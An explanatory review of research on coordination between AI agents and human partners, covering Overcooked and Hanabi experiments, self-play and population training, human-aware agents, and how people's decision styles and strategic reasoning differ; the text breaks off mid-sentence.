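# Coordination between AI agents and human partners who decide differently

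## What does coordinating with a partner require, and how do people's decisions differ?

Human-AI coordination research studies how artificial agents and people can work together on a task whose result depends on both of them. Much of this research uses cooperative games, because a game yields a record of every move and a single score for the pair. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used one, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players the same reward.

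In one kitchen, one soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. The person is close to the finished soup and the dishes, and the AI agent is facing the unfinished pot. The person has the shorter route from the onions to the pots, and the agent has the shorter route to the serving counter, so the efficient plan is for the person to turn around and fetch an onion while the agent serves the soup. But the person, with a finished soup within reach, goes for a plate. The agent keeps heading for its dish dispenser, as if the person were fetching the onion. Both are now fetching dishes for the same soup, and neither is getting the onion for the other pot.

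An onlooker could have guessed what the person was about to do from where the person stood. That guess would have used theory of mind, which is the ability to infer another's beliefs, goals or plans and use them to predict what the other will do. The agent in this scene made no such inference. It had a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that worked well only with a partner who would fetch the onion. When researchers write that an agent "expects" something of its partner, they often mean only that its policy suits a partner who behaves that way. This expectation, or partner model, can be a separate prediction that the agent computes, or it can be implicit in the policy.

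*Overcooked* is a common-payoff game, meaning all players receive the same reward, so one player's mistake lowers everyone's reward. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small example in which the agent picks an action that yields 8 if the partner replies well and 1 if the partner does not. The table below adds a cautious action that yields 5 either way (the 5 is invented for the arithmetic). Each cell shows the reward that both players receive.

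| Agent's action | Partner makes the efficient move | Partner does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the partner | 8 | 1 |
| Work alone | 5 | 5 |

If the partner makes the efficient move with probability *q*, relying on the partner earns 8*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 7*q* on average. This is more than the 5 earned by working alone only when *q* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. The best response, meaning the policy that earns most against a given partner, is therefore to rely on the partner when *q* is above that threshold and work alone when it is below. An agent whose partner model sets *q* to 1 will always rely on the partner. If the partner's actual *q* is 0.3, the agent will average 3.1 instead of the 5 it could earn by working alone.

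The same overestimate does no harm in a contest. In the competitive version of the example, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply, which would leave the agent with 3, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why agents that had only played against other AI agents could still beat human experts at games such as Go.

### Optimising and its alternatives

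Optimising here means choosing the action with the highest expected value. An optimiser multiplies each possible payoff by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the largest sum. This is easy with two actions and two outcomes. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), by the economist Herbert Simon, describes the "economic man" of traditional theory, who could do it for any decision because he had ample knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences and great skill in computation. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), sets out what this ideal requires. The chooser must know every alternative, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how he values those consequences now and later, and compare them all on one scale, however different they are.

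Simon's replacement is a search with a rule for ending it. The chooser has some idea of how good a result ought to be, called an aspiration level, looks for alternatives, and takes the first one that reaches it. Simon named this satisficing. With experience, aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. Simon granted that in the long run a chooser with shifting aspirations might make the same choices as an optimiser who accounts for the resources used in searching, though the satisficer never has to work out what further search would be worth.

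The cook who reaches for the plate fits this description well. A finished soup and a nearby plate will produce a delivery, and the cook may never consider whether an onion would produce more deliveries by the end of the game. Unlike an optimiser's choice, a satisficer's depends on which acceptable option turns up first as well as on the payoffs, so a partner model that contains only the payoffs omits information needed to predict the cook.

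Two people can want the same outcome and still fail to predict each other, because each has simplified the problem in his own way. Simon came across this in 1934–35 when he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department managed jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's purpose, and neither seemed to want the other's territory, but they always disagreed about how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted money until an extra dollar did equal good in either use. But they had no way of measuring that good, and their rough ideas of it clashed. One man saw a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, while the other saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance.

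Besides satisficing, people depart from optimising by using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that skip most of the calculation, and by relying on intuitive answers that come to mind before any calculation starts.

Attitudes to risk also change choices, even when nobody is making a mistake. Suppose a person choosing between the two rows of the table thinks the partner will come through with probability *q* = 0.6. Relying on the partner is worth 5.2 on average, slightly more than the safe 5. But if the person values a payoff by its square root, a textbook way to represent risk aversion, relying on the partner is worth 0.6 × 2.83 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.10 and working alone is worth 2.24. This person works alone unless *q* exceeds about 0.68, whereas an expected-value maximiser would switch at 0.57. When *q* is between those two figures, they choose differently even though both are competent and have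 the same information and reward.

Human partners can also be slower than an agent expects. Carroll and colleagues built a planning agent that computed the best joint plan for both cooks and recomputed it after every step. It performed much worse with a model of human play than with a copy of itself. Much of the drop seemed to come from timing, since the agent planned for a partner who moved optimally and human play is a good deal slower. A person with the right plan can still arrive too late if the agent hasn't allowed for the delay.

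### How psychologists measure decision styles

A decision style is a person's typical way of choosing. The usual questionnaire for measuring it is the General Decision-Making Style inventory, which the psychologists Scott and Bruce published in 1995. According to UBC Sauder's guide, *General Decision Making Style (GDMS)*, people rate 25 statements on a five-point scale and receive a score for each of five styles: rational, intuitive, dependent (seeking advice), avoidant (putting decisions off) and spontaneous. One statement for the spontaneous style is "I generally make snap decisions." A person can score high on several styles. The five-part structure seems sound, since *Psychometric Study of Two Decision-Making Measures* (2024) recovered it from the answers of 1,562 adults. People retested a month or two later get similar scores, though the samples were small.

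People's style scores are only weakly related to how well they do on a set of tests of decision-making competence. On a scale from −1 to 1, the guide lists a correlation of .22 for the rational style and −.29 for the spontaneous style, and no significant relation for the intuitive style. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 8 percent of the differences in people's test scores.

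The Cognitive Reflection Test gives people problems that have a tempting wrong answer, rather than asking them to describe how they think. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. The original test has three such problems, and the score is the number answered correctly. Stagnaro, Pennycook and Rand (2018), in *Performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test is stable across time*, pooled 11 online experiments and found 3,302 people who had taken the test at least twice. Their first and last scores correlated at .806. In the quarter of the sample with the longest gaps between tests, nearly three years on average, the correlation was still .755. They also cite earlier evidence that some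 people who do poorly on tests of this kind describe themselves as analytic thinkers, which is a reason to be wary of questionnaires.

The test's items are well known, which makes its scores harder to interpret. In a community sample of 2,272 people, Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, found that 44 percent had met these or similar problems before, and that these people scored higher. *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?* (Haigh, 2016) reports that, among 142 volunteers, those who had seen the items before averaged 2.36 correct answers, compared with 1.48 for those who had not. Familiarity probably explains only part of that gap. When Stagnaro and colleagues followed the same individuals over time, each earlier exposure added only 0.14 points. People who went on to take the test often had already scored above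 average on their first recorded attempt, though some of them may have seen the items elsewhere. A high score can therefore come from reflection or from remembering the answers.

Satisficing is a central idea, but it has the weakest measures. The original Maximization Scale, which Barry Schwartz and colleagues published in 2002, has 13 items such as "I never settle for second best", and researchers classed high scorers as maximisers and low scorers as satisficers. By 2016 there were 11 rival measures with conflicting definitions. In *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, Cheek and Schwartz (2016) proposed keeping two components, the goal of getting the best option and the strategy of searching widely for it. Many of the scales had also counted difficulty in deciding. Cheek and Goebel (2020), in *What does it mean to maximize?*, tested that component on 336 people and found that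 it correlated at .85 with ordinary indecisiveness and at −.01 with wanting the best. Older findings about "maximisers" may therefore partly reflect indecisiveness. Turner, Rim and colleagues (2012), in *The Maximization Inventory*, gave satisficing its own scale instead of treating it as a low maximising score.

People differ in lasting ways in how they make decisions, and the evidence for this is most convincing when it comes from tasks they have to perform. *Robustness of Adult Decision-Making Competence* reports that scores on a battery of decision-making tasks at age 19 correlated with scores on its adult version at age 30, even after controlling for cognitive ability. But all of these instruments measure how people decide alone, and a person's choice with a partner also depends on what they expect the partner to do.

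### Level-k reasoning and the guessing game

Economists study that second ingredient with the guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to a set fraction of the average, say 2/3, wins a prize. Someone who gives the other players no thought might pick at random, or pick 50 because it is the midpoint. Someone who assumes the others do this expects an average of 50 and picks two thirds of it, 33.3. A player who expects the others to pick 33.3 picks 22.2, one who expects 22.2 picks 14.8, and so on towards 0.

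This is level-k reasoning. A level-0 player does not reason strategically, and a player at each higher level chooses the best response to players one level below. A level-*k* player chooses 50 × (2/3)^*k*. If everyone reasons without limit, and knows that everyone else does, they all choose 0. That is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

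Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play the game for money. In the sessions with the fractions 1/2 and 2/3, nobody chose 0 in the first round and only 6 percent chose a number below 10. Almost half of the choices were close to one or two steps of reasoning, and at most a tenth reached three or more. With the fraction 2/3, the average choice was 36.73, which puts the winning number near 24.5. A perfect reasoner who assumed the others were too would have picked 0 and lost to people who had thought two steps ahead, and that player's only error would have been in the partner model.

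A player who chooses a number such as 33 may be unable to reason further, or may reason perfectly well but doubt that the others will. A game with only two players separates these explanations. The target, two thirds of the average, is then always nearer to the lower number, so 0 wins or ties whatever the other person does, and beliefs about that person don't matter. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reviews an earlier experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel in which only 10 percent of students and 37 percent of the audience at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0 in this version. Doubts about the other player cannot explain why most people chose a higher number, so most had not seen how the game works.

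A person's level of strategic reasoning may not carry over from one game to another. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) had the same people play ten games from two families. Individual levels were moderately consistent across the "undercutting" games, which showed the payoffs in a grid. In the two-person guessing games, where each player had a separate range and target, a person's level in one game did not predict their level in the next. Quizzes on strategic and general intelligence mostly failed to predict levels in either family. Georganas and colleagues conclude that people have several heuristics and that the situation triggers one or another. A level estimated in one task is therefore a shaky basis for an agent to predict what the same person will do in a different task.

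### Mismatched conventions and mismatched decision processes

When the fraction in the guessing game is 1, players have to match the average itself. Nagel points out that with more than two players, any number is an equilibrium if everyone picks it. Further steps of reasoning don't help, because the best response to everyone else picking 50 is also to pick 50. A group that has settled on 50 and a group that has settled on 80 each coordinate perfectly among themselves, but they will fail to coordinate when they first meet.

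A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners use it. Some failures between people and AI agents happen because their conventions differ. Carroll and colleagues describe several, though they caution that their interpretation of the behaviour is speculative. In a kitchen with two pots, agents that had trained with copies of themselves used only the top one, and would stand waiting for a soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, such agents usually relied on everyone moving in one direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In the card game *Hanabi*, where players may give each other only limited hints, agents had come to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that a partner's newest card was playable. No human would read the hint that way,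 but this is not because of a mistake in their reasoning.

The other kind of failure occurs when the partners make decisions in different ways. One may look for the best action while the other accepts one that is good enough. The person may also reason through one step when the agent assumes ten, or need an extra second to turn round. Agreeing on a convention does not fix this. Even if the two cooks agree that the person handles onions and the agent handles dishes, the person will still be slower than the agent's plan allows for.

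A person with an unfamiliar convention can do as well as anybody once the partner adopts it. But if a person's way of deciding loses time or misses opportunities, the best score the pair can reach is lower, even when the agent knows exactly what the person will do. Carroll and colleagues estimated this best score by training an agent directly with the model of human play that they later used as the test partner. The agent scored less with this model than two self-trained agents scored together, which they attributed to human suboptimality. Self-trained agents scored much lower still when they met the same partner, and this further loss came from wrong expectations about conventions or ways of deciding.

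Mismatched conventions are also easier to fix than differences in how partners decide. A short instruction such as "use both pots" would be enough, and a few minutes of play may be too. In a cramped kitchen, people noticed that the agent would deliver soup by only one route and learned to keep out of its way. When the decision process differs, the agent has to find the best response to how the person actually decides, which in the payoff table could mean giving up a payoff of 8 and accepting 5.

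It may be impossible to tell from a single move which mismatch is present. The person who went for the plate may be following a convention that whoever is nearest the soup serves it, or may have taken the first useful thing in reach. If the person is following the convention, the agent should swap roles whenever the person is nearer the soup. If the person takes whatever is handy, that rule will fail as soon as something else is closer than the plate, and the agent would do better to watch what is within the person's reach.

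## Why do agents trained with other AI agents expect a partner who optimises?

Training alone can lead a cooking agent to assume that its partner will fetch the onion, even if nobody programs that assumption in. Agents for games of this kind usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and shift their policies towards those that earned more reward. This takes far more games than people could play, so researchers use another AI agent as the partner. In self-play, the partner is a copy of the agent being trained.

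### How self-play builds a partner into the policy

In each step of self-play, the agent and its copy observe the game from their own positions and use the same policy to choose their actions. Both players then receive the reward. The learning algorithm makes the choices that led to a high reward more likely, and the change applies to both players because they share the policy.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the goal of this process as

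π* = arg max *J*(π¹, π²)

where π¹ and π² are the two players' policies and *J* is the total reward they can expect together. The algorithm searches over both policies at once, so it is free to choose the partner that suits the agent best. A designer cannot do that with a person.

Take the earlier payoffs of 8 and 1 for relying on the partner, and let working alone now earn 4. Call the probability that the agent relies on its partner *p*, and the probability that the partner makes the efficient move *q*. The expected reward is

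*J* = *p*(1 + 7*q*) + 4(1 − *p*)

*J* changes at a rate of 7*q* − 3 as *p* increases, and at a rate of 7*p* as *q* increases. If both probabilities start at 0.5, these rates are 0.5 and 3.5, so the algorithm raises both. Raising either probability increases the gain from raising the other, and the process ends at *p* = *q* = 1, where the reward is 8 every time and each policy is a best response to the other.

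The finished policy contains no estimate of *q*. It always relies on the partner, which is right when *q* is above 3/7 (about 0.43). With a person who makes the efficient move 30 percent of the time, it still averages 3.1, as in the earlier example, when it could have had 4 by not relying on them. During training, *q* would not have stayed at 0.3, because the algorithm was also improving the partner, a copy of the agent, but it can't improve the person. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) calls such agents "brittle and stubborn" with new partners, because they have only had to coordinate with themselves.

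### Why the expectation is safe in a two-player contest

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, state the theorem that makes it safe to expect a perfect opponent there. For every finite game of this type,

max over *x* of min over *y* of *x*ᵀ*Ay* = min over *y* of max over *x* of *x*ᵀ*Ay* = *V*

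Here *A* is the table of payoffs to the first player, *x* and *y* are the probabilities with which the two players choose their actions, and *V* is a fixed number called the value of the game. On the left-hand side, the first player picks the best strategy assuming the opponent will make the most damaging reply. That strategy averages at least *V* against any opponent, and one who replies less well can only raise the average.

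An agent that expects a perfect opponent can still miss winnings against a weaker one. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time breaks even against someone who always plays rock, whereas paper would win every round. The agent's average payoff never falls below *V*, though. The common-payoff example also has an option that guarantees 4, but agents trained by self-play give up that guarantee to pursue the 8.

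Even in contests, self-play can fail to find the safe strategy. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play can be proved to converge in two-player zero-sum games where both sides see everything, such as chess and Go. In games with hidden information, simple self-play can cycle through strategies and end with policies that an opponent can exploit, though more careful versions do converge.

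The protection also depends on there being only two players. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) applied one self-play method, DORA, to two-player and seven-player versions of *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players command armies on a map of Europe and may support one another's moves. Neither version allowed negotiation, so players could signal only through their moves. In the two-player game, DORA reached superhuman strength without any human data. In the seven-player game, a single DORA agent did badly among six agents built on records of human play, and a single human-based agent did extremely poorly among six DORA agents. The seven-player game is still zero-sum overall, but a player has to work with some of the others to do well, and DORA had learned to do so in a way that only other DORA agents shared.

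A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that even unlimited computing power would not solve this. In their clearest example, two copies of an agent that learn from scratch in a cooperative game with an open communication channel would almost certainly not end up speaking English. They might communicate well in their own code, but an English speaker would not understand it.

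### The lever game

Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking beforehand. If both pull the same lever, they earn 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they earn nothing.

At the start of self-play, the agent and its copy pull levers at random, so each of the nine better levers earns 0.1 on average and the tenth earns 0.09. Suppose the network's random initial settings make the policy choose lever 4 slightly more often, 12 percent of the time. Lever 4 now earns 0.12 on average, more than any other, so the next update makes the policy choose it more often still. The copy has the same policy, so it changes in the same way, and before long both pull lever 4 every time and score 1.

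A second training run may settle on lever 7 for an equally trivial reason. Two strangers who have each settled on one of the nine levers this way match one time in nine, so their expected reward is 0.11. When Hu and colleagues repeated the training from 30 random starting points, the agents scored 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with separately trained partners. Two strangers could both choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, and they would then earn 0.9 every time. Self-play doesn't find this lever, since it earns slightly less when an agent plays with a copy of itself, but Hu and colleagues' own method, Other-Play, does.

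The same thing happens on a larger scale in *Hanabi*, where a perfect score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with one self-play method, varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 when paired with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 in cross-play, which pairs separately trained agents. In one bad pairing, an agent used a certain colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner understood it as a hint to play the second.

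A gap this large can be avoided. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) shows that self-play which strongly rewards randomness can lead agents to treat interchangeable options alike. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in *Hanabi*, a standard self-play algorithm scored 24.53 with copies and 15.63 in cross-play. With the extra randomness, it scored 24.48 and 24.43. But the agents trained this way averaged only 4.41 with a bot that follows the conventions of human players, so the extra randomness had not brought them any closer to the way people play.

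People rely on conventions at least as much as these agents do. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured this in *Hanabi* by calculating the exact probability that each played card would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. If cards fail less often than that, the players are probably reading more into the hints. Human players' cards failed 26 percentage points less often than expected from the literal information, compared with 22 percentage points for the most convention-reliant agents in the study. Much of the difference came from hints that point to a card other than the one they touch, which no agent used nearly as much. Yet the humans averaged 18.52 points a game and the most convention-reliant agents 24.16, so relying more on conventions does not necessarily mean playing better. The human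 games came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, and casual players may use fewer.

### Situations that never come up in training

An agent can also fail because it lacks practice, even when there is no convention to disagree about. A learning algorithm improves a policy using the situations that come up in training. As the copy it trains with gets better, that copy stops leaving plates in odd places or fetching a second dish for the same soup, so the agent gets fewer chances to learn what to do when a partner does these things. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested this with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released. When a human player left plates on several counters, the agents would stand in a corner or repeatedly put an onion down and pick it up again, even though they had every skill they needed to make another soup.

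Gessler and colleagues isolate the effect in a small guessing task. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Whichever she presses, an odd-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He can always guess correctly by checking whether the number is odd or even, so he needs no agreement with Alice. But ten pairs trained by self-play did well together and failed with partners from other pairs, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with all ten Alices.

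They then tested how much of the trouble in *Overcooked* comes from this. They trained ten agents separately, repeatedly saved situations from games between them, and used those situations as starting points for further self-play, so no agent ever trained with another. The table shows average scores before and after this change.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with a copy | Ordinary self-play: with a stranger | Varied starts: with a copy | Varied starts: with a stranger |
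|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage explains most of the gap between agents' scores with copies of themselves and their scores with strangers. This is clearly right for Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, the kitchen where players have to agree on a direction of travel, the remedy doubled scores with strangers but left a gap of 71 points. The remedy also used situations that the test partners had created. To do the same for human partners, a designer would have to know in advance what situations people's errors and habits lead to.

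Wider coverage helped much less in Gessler and colleagues' new kitchens, where only one cook can see which recipe to make. In one kitchen, ordinary self-play agents scored 164 with copies of themselves and −12 with strangers (scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points). Agents trained from varied starting points scored 165 and −16. The agents had invented private signals for the recipe, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, and practice in more situations did not make those signals clearer to a stranger.

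Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained on arbitrary kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones that people use. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested self-play across many environments. In their foraging task, two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions did well with new positions but worse with a new partner. When the positions and the partner were both new, these agents earned about half as much as an agent that had also trained with a varied set of partners. Self-play agents trained on many kitchens also still differed in their habits. When holding an onion just below a pot, some tended to turn to the pot and others to walk away to the left.

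### Training in a population

In population-based training, an agent learns with a group of other agents instead of a single copy of itself. In the version that Carroll and colleagues used, the algorithm draws pairs from the population, trains them together and records their scores. It then replaces the worst performers with copies of the best and slightly changes the copies' training settings. Training with several partners ought to make each agent more flexible.

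The lever game shows why this may not work. Suppose a population has four agents, three that pull lever 4 and one that pulls lever 7. Each agent on lever 4 matches two of its three possible partners, while the agent on lever 7 matches none, so it learns to pull lever 4. Replacing the worst performer has the same effect. Once all four pull the same lever, each is in effect training with copies of itself, and a second population may have settled on a different lever. Strouse and colleagues note more generally that a common payoff encourages the members of a population to play alike.

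Hu and colleagues tried a simple version in *Hanabi*, with two populations of four agents, and the results looked better than this. Agents averaged about 23.5 points with partners from their own population and 20 with partners from the other. But the populations used colour hints in very different ways, and they played well together mainly because they seldom gave any. Hu and colleagues found these agents hard for a human to play with. They also caution that the cross-play score of 20 is not directly comparable with the earlier 2.52, because the two populations were more alike in design than the 12 self-play agents in the earlier test.

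Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that an agent can raise its average score across a population while remaining unable to work with some members. They add that ordinary population-based training does nothing explicit to keep the members different.

Another problem is that all the partners keep learning, so an agent with an awkward habit can do well if the others learn to work around it. If the designer freezes the partners' policies before training the agent, as Strouse and colleagues do, the agent has to adapt to them.

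### An optimal partner or a copy of oneself?

Carroll and colleagues write about agents that assume a partner is "optimal or similar to them", which are two different assumptions. Their planning agent assumed an optimal partner, since it carried out its part of the best joint plan as if the other cook would do the same. Their self-play agents assumed a partner similar to themselves. In the two kitchens where the researchers could run both types, a pair of planners outscored a pair of self-play agents, so the self-play agents had learned to suit a less than optimal partner with the same weaknesses as their own.

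Narrow coverage cannot explain the planner's poor scores with the model of human play, because it can plan from any situation that arises.

For many purposes, expecting a copy of itself leads an agent to much the same place as expecting an optimal partner, because self-play improves the copy along with the agent until the copy is close to an optimiser. "Models the partner as optimal" is therefore a fair description of the agent that always goes for the 8. It doesn't explain the failure with the levers well, because a partner who always pulls lever 7 can be playing optimally, since two players who both pull it get a perfect score, and still score nothing with an agent that pulls lever 4.

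Expecting a less rational partner doesn't solve the lever problem either. Hu and colleagues trained agents by level-k reasoning, starting from a partner that acts at random. In the lever game, the nine better levers are equally good responses to a random partner, so the choice is as arbitrary as before. In *Hanabi*, the best of their ten levels averaged only 6.87 in cross-play. An agent that allows for human error still needs to know which convention the person is using.

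An agent can also form a partner model that is more than a habit built into its policy, if training rewards it. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained *Overcooked* agents that had a memory but no component for modelling others. Their partners varied in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could decide which job the partner did. At the start of a game, a simple statistical model could predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory no better than chance, but its accuracy rose as the agent saw more of the partner. The memory held less of this information when the agent had trained with a single fixed partner, and least when it had trained with the full range of partners but could not choose their jobs. The agents therefore learned most about a partner's abilities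 when they could act on what they learned, and meeting different partners was not enough by itself.

Recent work with language models suggests that the training objective matters more than the agent's ability. Chirra and colleagues had models write game-playing policies as computer programs, test them only in games between copies, and revise them. Some runs had the goal of scoring well with a copy and others the goal of scoring well with independently written partners, with the same model and computing budget. When the goal was to score well with a copy, more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with copies, but the gap between those scores and their scores with independently written partners grew. When the goal was to score well with independently written partners, more capable models wrote programs that worked better with them. Chirra and colleagues note that the knowledge language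 models share from their training text may help their programs coordinate. But the models had this knowledge under both goals, and the more capable ones still wrote more specialised programs when the goal was to score well with a copy.

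## What happens when these agents are paired with people?

Carroll and colleagues tested how much agents' performance drops when they train only with other agents and are then paired with a person, and whether training with a model of human play helps. They used five kitchen layouts, each of which makes coordination hard in a different way.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Human–human games |
|---|---|---|
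| Cramped Room | The cooks share a small space and easily collide | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to travel round a ring without blocking each other | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | The good strategy, passing onions over the counter, is not obvious | 15 |

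The last column counts the games they recorded between pairs of people hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped games that scored below roughly what one person could score alone. They then split each kitchen's games in two and trained a model on each half by behaviour cloning, which means training it to copy recorded human actions. One model served as a practice partner, and the other as a human proxy, which stands in for a person during testing.

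The test compared three main kinds of agent. The first was trained through self-play and the second through population-based training, with a population of three. The third, the human-aware agent, practised with the cloned human. In four of the five kitchens, it began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone, because agents paired with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do the cooking and never learned to play well themselves.

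### Results with the proxy and with 60 people

The agents from self-play and population-based training did far worse with the proxy as partner than with copies of themselves. They struggled even to match the cloned practice partner, which was trained to imitate people rather than to maximise a reward. The human-aware agent did better than both.

The accuracy a human model needs seems to depend on how the agent uses it. In the two kitchens where planning was feasible, a planner did well when it had the proxy's exact policy, but much worse when it relied on the other cloned model, which was built from the same kind of games. Both players acted deterministically in the planning tests, so one wrong prediction could trap the pair in a loop for the rest of the game.

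Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. Scores differed significantly between kinds of agent (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The F statistic compares the variation in scores between kinds of agent with the variation among games played with the same kind. The p-value means that if the agents were equally good, fewer than one in a hundred experiments would show a difference at least this large. The human-aware agent scored higher than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01), and in some kitchens it and its human partner outscored pairs of people.

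The evidence is less firm than these figures suggest. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, spread fairly evenly over the three kinds of agent, in which people seemed to be probing the agent instead of cooking, for instance by getting in its way. With those games included, F falls to 4.10 and the lead over self-play just misses significance (p = .06). The paper gives a p-value below .01 for this F, but with 2 and 250 degrees of freedom the correct value is about .02. The 224 degrees of freedom in the main result also show that the analysis treated each game as independent, although each person played up to five. One person's games tend to resemble each other, so this usually makes a result look more certain than it is.

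The human-aware agent outperformed its rivals in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues trace its weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to the cloned model, which represented people there very poorly, so the agent had again learned to expect the wrong partner. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, training went badly and the agent left most of the hard work to the human.

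The advantage was also smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that people, unlike the proxy, can learn an agent's habits and adjust to them, and that this mostly helps the agents with the strangest habits. The comparison is inexact because they improved the training settings after the human study and updated only the proxy results.

### Predicting what people do

If an agent's policy suits a partner like itself, that policy can also be used to predict what the partner will do. Carroll and colleagues put each policy in the person's position and measured the probability it gave to the action the person took. They scored each prediction by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. A model that gives equal probability to each of the game's six actions scores −ln(1/6), or about 1.8, while one that gives the person's action a probability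 of 0.001 scores about 6.9.

The self-play and population-trained agents predicted people badly, while the cloned models did reasonably well. The scoring replaced every probability below 0.001 with 0.001, which improved the self-play and population-trained agents' scores most because they were most often confident and wrong.

This is good evidence that the agents had the wrong partner model, but it does not show what was wrong with that model, because different kinds of error are counted the same way. If the agent would go clockwise and the person goes anticlockwise, the prediction fails because they follow different conventions. If the agent would move and the person pauses for a moment, it fails because they act at different speeds.

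The games give some clues, because the human-aware agent lacked some of the self-play agents' fixed habits. The self-play agents waited at one pot, while the human-aware agent used either pot, depending on the situation. In the ring, the self-play agents did not give way. The human-aware agent kept to the shorter route when it was carrying a plate to a soup, but tended to go along with the person's choice of route when it was bringing onions. These are informal observations, without a count of how often each behaviour occurred.

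### Knowledge of people or practice with a noisy partner?

An agent trained with a cloned human learns something about how people play, but it also meets a partner whose actions are more random than a trained agent's. This randomness leads to more varied situations, which might improve the agent even if the clone didn't play like a person. Carroll and colleagues consider it unlikely that this variety explains the improvement, because population-based training should also have made agents more robust, yet it did not solve the problem. The planner that assumed an optimal partner also did poorly, even though it could plan from any situation.

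The point about population-based training is weak, since a population of three similar agents gives little variety. The planner is better evidence, but it was tested in only two kitchens and only with the proxy. The rival explanation has also gained support since 2019. In these same kitchens, Gessler and colleagues closed most of the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners by varying the situations self-play started from, although all the partners were AI agents.

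The 2019 experiment shows that training an agent with a clone of human play helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the clone's likeness to people. Testing that directly would require another agent, trained with a partner that is as random as the clone but does not play like a person.

### One agent at two speeds

Human partners are slower than the agents are designed for. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) studied this mismatch in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*. They trained one self-play agent for *Overcooked* and ran it at two speeds. In the first study, the agent acted in every frame of the game. In the second, the same policy waited between actions for intervals drawn from recordings of human pairs. In the final samples, 91 people played with the fast agent, 85 played with the slowed agent, and 62 pairs of people played together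 for comparison. Everyone played 20 rounds and earned 20 cents for each soup their team delivered.

To measure success, Roessling and colleagues divided the score of the human-AI teams by the score of the better uniform team:

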